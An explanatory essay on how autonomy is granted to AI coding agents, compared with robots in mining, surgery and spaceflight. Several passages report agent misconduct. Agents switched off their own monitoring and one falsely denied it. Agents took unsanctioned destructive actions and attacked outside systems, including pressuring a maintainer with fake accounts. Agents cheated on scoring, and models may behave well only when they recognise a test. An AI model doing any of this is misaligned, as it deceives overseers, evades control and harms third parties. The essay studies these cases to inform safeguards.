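**Independent checks** are hard to evaluate. In a common design for self-driving cars, one channel proposes an action, a monitor approves or rejects it, and a third channel brings the car to a low-risk state if necessary. Suppose the first channel fails once in 1,000 trials and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. Multiplying these rates to predict one accident in a million trials is valid only if the monitor is as reliable on the cases where the first channel fails as on all the others. It may not be, because conditions such as fog can make both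 fail. Bishop and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can measure a monitor's value separately from the vehicle it monitors, and that adding one doesn't reduce the number of miles needed to demonstrate safety.

**Readiness assessments** grade how mature a system is. Hobbs and colleagues, from several US space and defence organisations, propose nine levels for the autonomy itself and nine more for how far people trust it. Separating the two is useful because high trust in an immature system is a warning sign. But the levels contain no failure rates. Level 4 requires a "relatively small but sufficient" number of test scenarios, without saying how many that is. The scale is also inconsistent in places, since level 7 describes the code as an early prototype although level 6 already requires it to meet flight standards.

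A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo uses one when it approves software for release. Crash statistics arrive too late for that decision, but Waymo uses them afterwards to check whether the process worked. The weakness of a safety case is that the developer usually writes it and wants it to succeed. The argument can also look complete while resting on a false assumption, such as the belief of DART's testers that the software didn't use the receiver's speed measurements. To guard against this, Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence that the developer built the system well and for separate, independent evidence, including statistical tests, that it works.

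### The four fields compared

| | Bomb disposal | Surgery | Mining | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Demonstrations, short trials, technicians' opinions | Tests on animals and cadavers, some patient trials, similarity to earlier devices | Commissioning tests, risk assessments, incident records | Ground tests, checkouts, data from earlier drives or flights |
| Who decides | Armed forces choose the functions; the technician chooses when to use them | The regulator permits sale; the surgeon starts each use | The company, subject to the regulator's review | The agency or contractor; on Mars, also the drivers for each drive |
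| Limits | Software moves the robot; people make decisions about explosives | A stated operation and part of the body | A controlled area with mapped roads | Slip and tilt limits, keep-out zones, approach corridors |
| Fallback | Stop, or return along the outward path (proposed) | Stop, and let the surgeon finish if possible | Stop and wait | Rovers stop; a spacecraft near another retreats |
| Withdrawal of autonomy | The technician takes the controls | The surgeon operates by hand; hospitals stop using the robot | Staff drive the machine; the regulator can prohibit an activity | Drivers plan the next path themselves; controllers send commands, if there is a link |

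None of the four fields seems to have published a failure rate that a machine had to beat before it got more autonomy, but they set some conditions in advance. DARPA required Orbital Express to fly freely without step-by-step approvals, and Western Australia asks mines for "equivalent or better" safety compared with using drivers. Perseverance's drivers worked out their 20-metre cap before the drive.

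In other cases, the justification came afterwards. The Remote Agent project skipped a trial when time was short, and its developers later took the omission as a sign of confidence. Orbital Express's planners counted an unplanned rendezvous towards later objectives. That may have been reasonable, but they hadn't set the rendezvous as a test.

### Why the order matters

The 5% in the bound holds only if the team sets the terms of the test beforehand. Suppose a robot fails 31% of the time, and its developers want eight successes in a row. After each failed batch, they make a small repair that doesn't change the failure rate and start again. The chance of a perfect batch is 5% on the first attempt, but the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 40%. If they report only the last batch, their result looks exactly like SRT-H's.

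The physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, describes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* how NASA gradually loosened its rules for certifying the shuttle's main engines. At first, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time for which an engine would be certified. Later, NASA allowed one set of turbine blades to run for as long as it had taken the earliest known cracks to appear, which left no safety margin. Some people then proposed counting only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

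The seals whose failure destroyed Challenger had a similar history. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one of them to a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed. Officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected any erosion, so the erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the seals. Officials used each safe return as an argument for accepting the same risk on the next flight.

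Changing a criterion is sometimes justified, and Perseverance's drivers had good grounds for relaxing their slip limits at the ripple. A change can be judged by whether the team based the new rule on an explanation of what happened and wrote the rule down before the next attempt. Earlier successes alone don't meet the first condition, however many there have been.

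## How autonomy is granted to AI agents today

A company can change how much an AI agent may do by editing a settings file. By contrast, a mine operator first has to mark junctions and put up radio masts, and the maker of a surgical robot has to wait for FDA authorization. Autonomy for agents is therefore easy to grant and usually easy to take back, but people can also grant it without much thought. The best figures on how people grant it come from software development, which made up nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found among users of the company's API.

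### What an agent can reach

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. If the agent has only a copy of the shop's code and some made-up orders, it can reproduce the bug and write a fix, and a mistake will probably just waste an afternoon. If it also has the password to the live database, it can refund customers or delete their orders. The choice of tools and accounts therefore determines much of the risk before the agent starts.

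The developer can restrict the agent further with a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can't reach other files or the internet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure it for each new capability. Limits on time and spending, say two hours and $50 for the repair, stop an agent that keeps trying things that don't work. They don't prevent a single bad command, since deleting a table of orders takes a second and costs almost nothing.

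With approval prompts, the agent needs permission for each step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before running any command or changing any file. People can also check the work later. A colleague who reviews the repair before it goes into the live shop can still prevent harm, but a log of commands that have already run can only help people find and undo the damage.

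### Five levels and one bug

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. Its example is a research report on the economics of AI, but the levels apply just as well to the double charges.

| Level | User's role | How the shop's fault gets fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer finds the fault and plans the repair. The agent explains code or suggests the next lines when asked. |
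| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and split the work. The agent writes tests while the developer repairs the payment code, and the developer can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes the repair but asks for advice, for example on whether two identical orders within a minute are a mistake. The developer can comment or pause it, but may not be able to take over. |
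| 4 | Approver | The agent settles such questions itself. It stops only if it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a step that needs approval, such as changing the live shop. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent repairs the fault and updates the live shop. The developer can read the log and switch the agent off, but can't steer it. |

A developer who approves every command isn't an "approver" in this sense, because an agent that has to ask before each action has very little autonomy. The numbers also don't match Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

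Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The same agent, with the same model and tools, could work on the double charges at any of the five levels. Johnson and colleagues made much the same distinction for robots, between self-directedness and self-sufficiency. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

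The claim is more convincing for reducing autonomy than for increasing it. A developer can require even a very capable agent to ask more often. But level 4 works as described only if the agent is capable enough to recognise which of its actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list such recognition among the open questions. If the agent doesn't recognise that a test script also writes to the live database, it won't stop to ask.

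### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes that a third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, to show that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The third party would run its own tests and issue the certificate if the results agreed with the developer's case. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so giving the agent access to a new database would require a renewal.

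Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level of autonomy by first letting it work alone. If it doesn't reach a set score, a person on standby gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until it reaches that score. The level depends on how much help the agent needed.

This test doesn't quite fit the certificate. It measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but the certificate is supposed to cap what the agent does without asking. An agent that can't fix the double charges alone would get a low level, yet it might still change the live shop without permission while trying to. To test the cap, the third party would have to count the consequential actions the agent takes without asking.

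Frequent updates are another difficulty, as they are for Western Australia's rule that mines trace each test to a software version. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor changes, but this again depends on someone correctly judging which changes are minor. They also acknowledge that a lower autonomy level doesn't always mean less risk. An agent at level 4 that needs only one click to do what a level 5 agent does alone is about as dangerous.

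### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic's study looked at how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.)

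Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and people who don't trust the tool probably stop using it long before their 750th session.

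The interruptions are also weak evidence of safety. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Another 7% came from people who already had enough help to continue alone. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt, or whether they stepped in before the harm was done.

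The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October and January, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from just under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. This growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy doesn't simply follow capability.

Anthropic goes further and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate in tests where mistakes had no consequences. A shop owner could sensibly give an agent such a task if the result is easy to check, but not if the agent would be working on the shop's live database.

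Anthropic examined 998,481 individual tool uses by agents that customers had built. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the tool uses and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. People were involved in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is least practical.

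Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and a few agents do most of them, so the average doesn't describe those agents well.

### Clicking "approve"

By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that approval prompts were not protecting people well. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts and started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

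Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, separate software that checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. Claude then usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Like Perseverance's slip checks, this fallback ends autonomous work after repeated trouble, before anyone has worked out the cause.

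To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
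|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have caught only six more commands. The testers rejected 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose, so developers may well do better on their own projects. But the testers also got worse as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That fits Bainbridge's warning about monitoring a display on which almost nothing happens.

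The data from real use are harder to interpret because users were not randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode, and the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Outside testers also tried to hijack Claude with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The usual calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate, but the attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the bound is closer to 4%.

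Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to carry out single actions. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more danger, because a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

In February Anthropic argued against laws that would require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. It has a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, but its evidence is good enough to show that requiring approval for every action is a poor safeguard. The evidence doesn't justify removing approvals for rare, high-stakes steps, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

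### Who decides, and what they know

The agent's developer chooses the default. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, made it available to all Claude Code users in July, and made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. Users who had already chosen another default kept it unless they agreed to switch. For everyone else, the change replaced most human approvals with software checks. For people who had switched off all checks, moving to auto mode gave the agent less autonomy.

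| | What they decide | What they know best | What they often can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safeguards and default permissions | Test results and patterns across many customers | What customers' agents do over a whole task, and who checks the result |
| Deploying company | Accounts, data and the modes its staff may use | Its own systems and what a failure would cost | How the developer trained the model, and failures elsewhere |
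| User | The task, approvals and interruptions | What the agent is supposed to achieve | Rare failures that other people have had |

In the shop, the developer who asks for the repair may know that the payment code is fragile, while Anthropic knows how often its classifier misses a dangerous command. Deciding whether to hand the live database over to the agent requires both facts, and one person is unlikely to know them both.

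### Outside assessors

Developers also write their own arguments that their agents are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for a series of numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It resembles a safety case and has the same weakness, since the company that wants to use the models wrote it. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

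In October, three researchers from METR, an outside organization, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve.

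The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing. METR had more access for two publications in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the extent of these redactions, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

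These terms were already better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team had, and no longer had a veto over their published analysis (reported by 春夏冬, 2026, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

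OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

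OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought the programme fell short of that promise.

The case for embedding assessors in AI companies is strong, because they can look for problems while the developer is still training and testing a model. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. But embedded assessors' findings are about the model and the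 company that built it, so a shop can't use them to judge whether its own database permissions are sensible.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it applied an earlier instruction not to send messages, which was about a different step. The other removed the connection to the monitor while moving a program to a new system, so that the result would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the connection.

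Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI thinks the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning an agent pushes too hard to finish its task, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The cases arose in internal coding tasks and were not among OpenAI's most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Whatever the explanation, the agents were able to change the monitoring while doing ordinary coding work. A person approving each change might have noticed, but Anthropic's experiment gives little reason to count on that. It would be safer to keep the monitor where the agent's account can't alter it, much as Britain keeps its mine-recognition software separate from the drone's controls. Logs would also be safer out of the agent's reach, because the false denial shows that an agent's own report of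 what it did can be wrong.

The break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, reached another company's systems. OpenAI called it the first known cyberattack that AI had carried out autonomously, and ABC News reports that OpenAI has since discovered several similar hacks. On 30 September, Painter (2026) stressed to a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

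OpenAI has also withdrawn autonomy from an agent. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests. The pause was easy because few people depended on the model. To pause an agent that has handled its payment code for a year, a shop would also need developers who can still repair that code by hand.

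## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

A shop that wants to let an agent work on its payment code could borrow rules from mines, hospitals and space agencies. Six of their practices have obvious software equivalents, which are usually cheaper. Whether these protect the shop as well depends on why the originals worked, and the originals often relied on a physical fact about the machine or its surroundings.

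### Granting autonomy by task

ROBODOC could only follow a planned path through rigid bone, so by clearing it to prepare thigh bones, the FDA determined nearly everything the machine would do.

An agent can also get permission for a single job, but this leaves open how it does the job. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

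According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. These runs show that an agent given a narrow task may still act outside it. They don't show how often a shop's coding agent would do the same, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

The owner therefore has to specify which accounts and tools the agent may use and which kinds of action it may take, and even that can be too loose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Deleting files was part of the job, so a list of permitted actions would probably have included deletion.

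### Restricting the setting

Mines keep people away from driverless trucks. This works fairly well because the company controls the ground, and a truck can't go far beyond its mapped roads.

A sandbox does the same for an agent, but one wrong setting can open it without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the real internet. In one case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software.

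A company can guard against this by running a script inside the sandbox that tries to reach an outside address, and starting the agent only if the attempt fails. It should repeat the check before every run, because someone may have changed the settings since the last one.

### Starting with reversible actions

The engineers on both projects had a good idea of which mistakes they could recover from. They could let AEGIS choose its own rocks because a wrong choice left only tiny pits in an uninteresting rock. The Orbital Express team practised fuel transfers while the two spacecraft were still joined.

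Programmers have better tools for undoing mistakes than any of the teleoperated fields, since they can keep every earlier version of their code and restore a database from a copy. But restoring data doesn't undo what other people did in the meantime. If an agent changes the price of a $900 laptop to $9, a developer can correct it in a minute, but the shop still has to deal with everyone who ordered one. An undo command also can't recall a sent email or a leaked password.

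*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public user reports of misbehaving agents, which give a rough idea of how often the damage lasts. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as harmless or recoverable, 17% as hard to repair and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports. The shares probably overstate how serious the typical mistake is, because people are more likely to post about serious losses than minor ones.

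### Keeping an independent check

ROBODOC's limit on where it could cut didn't depend on its file of cutting paths, so one bad file couldn't corrupt both.

Companies check agents with automated tests, human reviewers and other AI models. A model that reads the agent's reasoning is less independent than it seems. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and in AISI's study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) warn that such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning justified the attack. DART's collision avoidance had the same weakness because it relied on the same false position as the steering.

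The checks that worked in July didn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Scientific American reports that general monitoring detected unusual network traffic and that the maintainer rejected the code.

### Defining the fallback

A rover on firm ground can stop and wait for days. An agent can stop at once, but stopping halfway through a task may be worse than finishing it or never starting. Suppose an agent is converting a shop's 100,000 customer addresses to a new format, and someone switches the agent off after 60,000. If the shop's software can read only one format, it fails for 40,000 customers if it reads the new format, or 60,000 if it reads the old one.

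Databases prevent partly finished changes with transactions, which apply a whole group of changes or none of them, but a transaction covers only the database. If an agent charges a customer's card and stops before recording the order, the customer has paid for an order that was never recorded.

The owner therefore needs to choose a fallback for each step, as with a bomb disposal robot that has already picked something up. The agent might finish the current batch, undo it, or leave everything as it is and call a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists the design of an agent's emergency off-switch as an open question.

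### Withdrawing autonomy

When ROBODOC failed, surgeons finished the operation by hand. Withdrawing autonomy worked because the failure was obvious and someone in the room could do the job.

A company can cancel an agent's passwords in seconds, and AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. But discovery can take months. Anthropic found one of the four incidents it describes in August 2026, though it had happened in January. Cancelling the passwords also doesn't remove what the agent has already set up, such as a job scheduled to run every night, so somebody has to keep a record of everything it sets up and remove it.

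### New models and many copies

Western Australia's code calls for mines to retest their trucks after an upgrade. An agent's developer may replace the whole model several times a year, and the new one doesn't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

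Differences between models can be very large. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released within a week of each other, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, respectively. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

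The test has only 25 scenarios, so the difference between 0.8% and another OpenAI model's 1.1% means little. The difference between 8% and 63% is a good reason not to assume one model's record applies to another, even one from the same developer.

Copies of a model share its faults, as trucks in a fleet do, but the copies can fail almost simultaneously. Each truck has to reach a wet ramp before it slides, while a thousand copies of an agent can read the same misleading web page within a minute.

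Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could cheat on a task to pass an automated check, and most could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, in the first round | 33% |
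| A teammate's cheat that was accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 70% |

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid had told the agents in the first row that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, so their 33% is not a normal rate of cheating. The spread of cheating from one agent to another is more important, and suggests that a company should delete rejected work from any record its agents share, since marking it "rejected" offers little protection.

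### Attackers who can keep trying

Someone who wants to misuse an AI agent can design its task to defeat it, much as a bomb maker can design a bomb to defeat a disposal robot. The agent's attacker has the easier job, because a hidden instruction in a bug report takes little effort to write and can be changed and sent again.

In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, attackers got past the most resistant model's safeguards in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant one's in 11.4%. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within about 231 attempts on the first model and six on the second. But attackers differ a lot in skill, and only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, so a skilled one would probably need fewer attempts. The attempts were messages typed to the model, though, and instructions hidden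 in a file may work more or less often.

A low attack success rate is much less reassuring for an agent that reads messages from strangers than for one that sees only its owner's code. The owner can limit what an agent can do after it reads outside text, for example by removing its access to the live database for the rest of the task.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI model might infer from small details that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, which a haul truck can't do during commissioning. The model's trial record would then show only how it behaves when it detects a test.

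Järviniemi and colleagues found this problem when they tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each repeated two to five times. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
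| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look far safer, but they also considered much more often that someone might be testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell whether the newer models improved or recognised the test.

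Opus 5.5 never attempted a delivery in 300 runs. By the usual calculation, its true rate of attempts is at most 1%, or about 3% if repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way. Both bounds apply only to exercises that resemble the test. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, even 30,000 more such runs would be little evidence of how it would behave in a company's systems. GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles to an attack rather than the harm, so it might attack where doing so is easier.

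A model can also look worse than it is when it recognises a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated, and it might be more careful with real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real. That seems right, since an agent that can convince itself that real people are simulated is dangerous even if it is harmless when it recognises them as real.

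A model's answers to questions don't reliably show how it will act during a task. In a second experiment, the researchers simulated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and edited the summary of earlier work that it relied on. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

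More realistic tests should help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a test setup whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real use. That was in April, and newer models may be better at telling them apart. A more reliable approach is to collect evidence from real work while the agent has too little authority to do damage. The agent then has no simulation to recognise, although it may still behave better when it expects a person to review its work.

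### The case for moving faster

Software engineers can reasonably object that these practices come from fields where mistakes wreck machines or injure people. Software is far easier to test, copy, log and restore, so developers could grant agents autonomy much faster than operators granted it to trucks or surgical robots.

AI agents can be tested more often than surgical robots or spacecraft, and their runs can be replayed. STAR's team operated on four live pigs, while the eight models in AISI's exercises went through about 3,100 runs without risk to anybody. The researchers also replayed the moment before Mythos 5's attack 225 times with different information. DART's investigators could not return the spacecraft to a kilometre from its target to see what it would have done with a better speed measurement.

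Logs are another advantage. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' work for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no further case as severe as the four it knew about. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled before the July attacks, contains no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list.

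Simulated trials cover only the situations that someone thought to include, and logs help only if people search the right ones. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the January incident because it left out a set of tests with internet access.

The objection is strongest for work whose mistakes stay inside the company's own systems. An agent doing that work can go through more trials overnight than a surgical robot gets in years, and the company has little reason to move as slowly as a hospital. The objection is much weaker for payments, emails and actions on other people's computers, where mistakes can be permanent, as they can in surgery.

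### Illustration: an agent that maintains a shop's software

The following company and its numbers are invented. An online shop wants an agent to take over routine maintenance, and its developers write down the conditions for all four steps before starting the first.

| Step | Evidence needed to enter | Limits | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading:** the agent studies code and error reports and explains faults | A script in the sandbox fails to reach the internet or the live shop | A copy of the code, without passwords or customer data | Any route out of the sandbox |
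| **Proposing:** it writes repairs that a developer accepts or rejects | It correctly explains 80 of 100 old faults, with the original repairs hidden | At most ten proposals waiting for review | A proposal that weakens a test or a monitor |
| **Reversible changes:** it puts small repairs and routine updates into a test version of the shop | 300 such proposals in a row without a serious fault | No access to payment code, customer data or monitoring; a tested undo for every change | An undo that fails, or a change of a kind not on the list |
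| **Deployment:** it releases the same kinds of change to customers | 300 changes at the previous step without a serious fault, and a drill in which the automatic undo catches faults that developers planted | Only 1% of visitors for the first 15 minutes; a person approves anything irreversible | A wrong charge, lost data, or an undo that comes too late |

The developers hide the original repairs because an agent might otherwise look them up. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such lookups "solution contamination" and has looked for them in past test results. The developers limit the queue to ten proposals so that reviewers have time to read each one.

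Three hundred successes put the upper bound on the rate of serious faults at about 1%, which would be far too high if a change reached every customer at once. But only 1% of visitors get the new version at first. The shop takes 20,000 orders a day, or about 208 in 15 minutes, so a fault that shows up within 15 minutes affects about two orders. For faults like this, the small release protects customers more than a longer record would. It does very little against slower faults, such as a tax error that nobody sees until the end of the month, so the developers keep approving any change that could cause one.

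After a failure, the agent goes back at least one step. It can move up again once the developers have explained the failure and written down any new rule.

When the agent's developer replaces the model, the agent goes back to proposing changes. At 15 proposals a day, collecting another 300 would take four working weeks, and with monthly updates the agent would rarely get past that step. The shop has the new model redo the last 300 proposals overnight on a copy of the code, then requires only 60 new ones without a serious fault. Sixty successes put an upper bound of about 5% on the rate of serious faults, which the shop accepts for changes to a test version that it can undo in ten minutes. Before the new model can release anything to customers, it must still complete all 300 changes at the third step. If updates come too often for that, people keep approving the releases.

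The developers also fix one in ten faults themselves, including some in the payment code, so they can take over if the shop has to switch the agent off.
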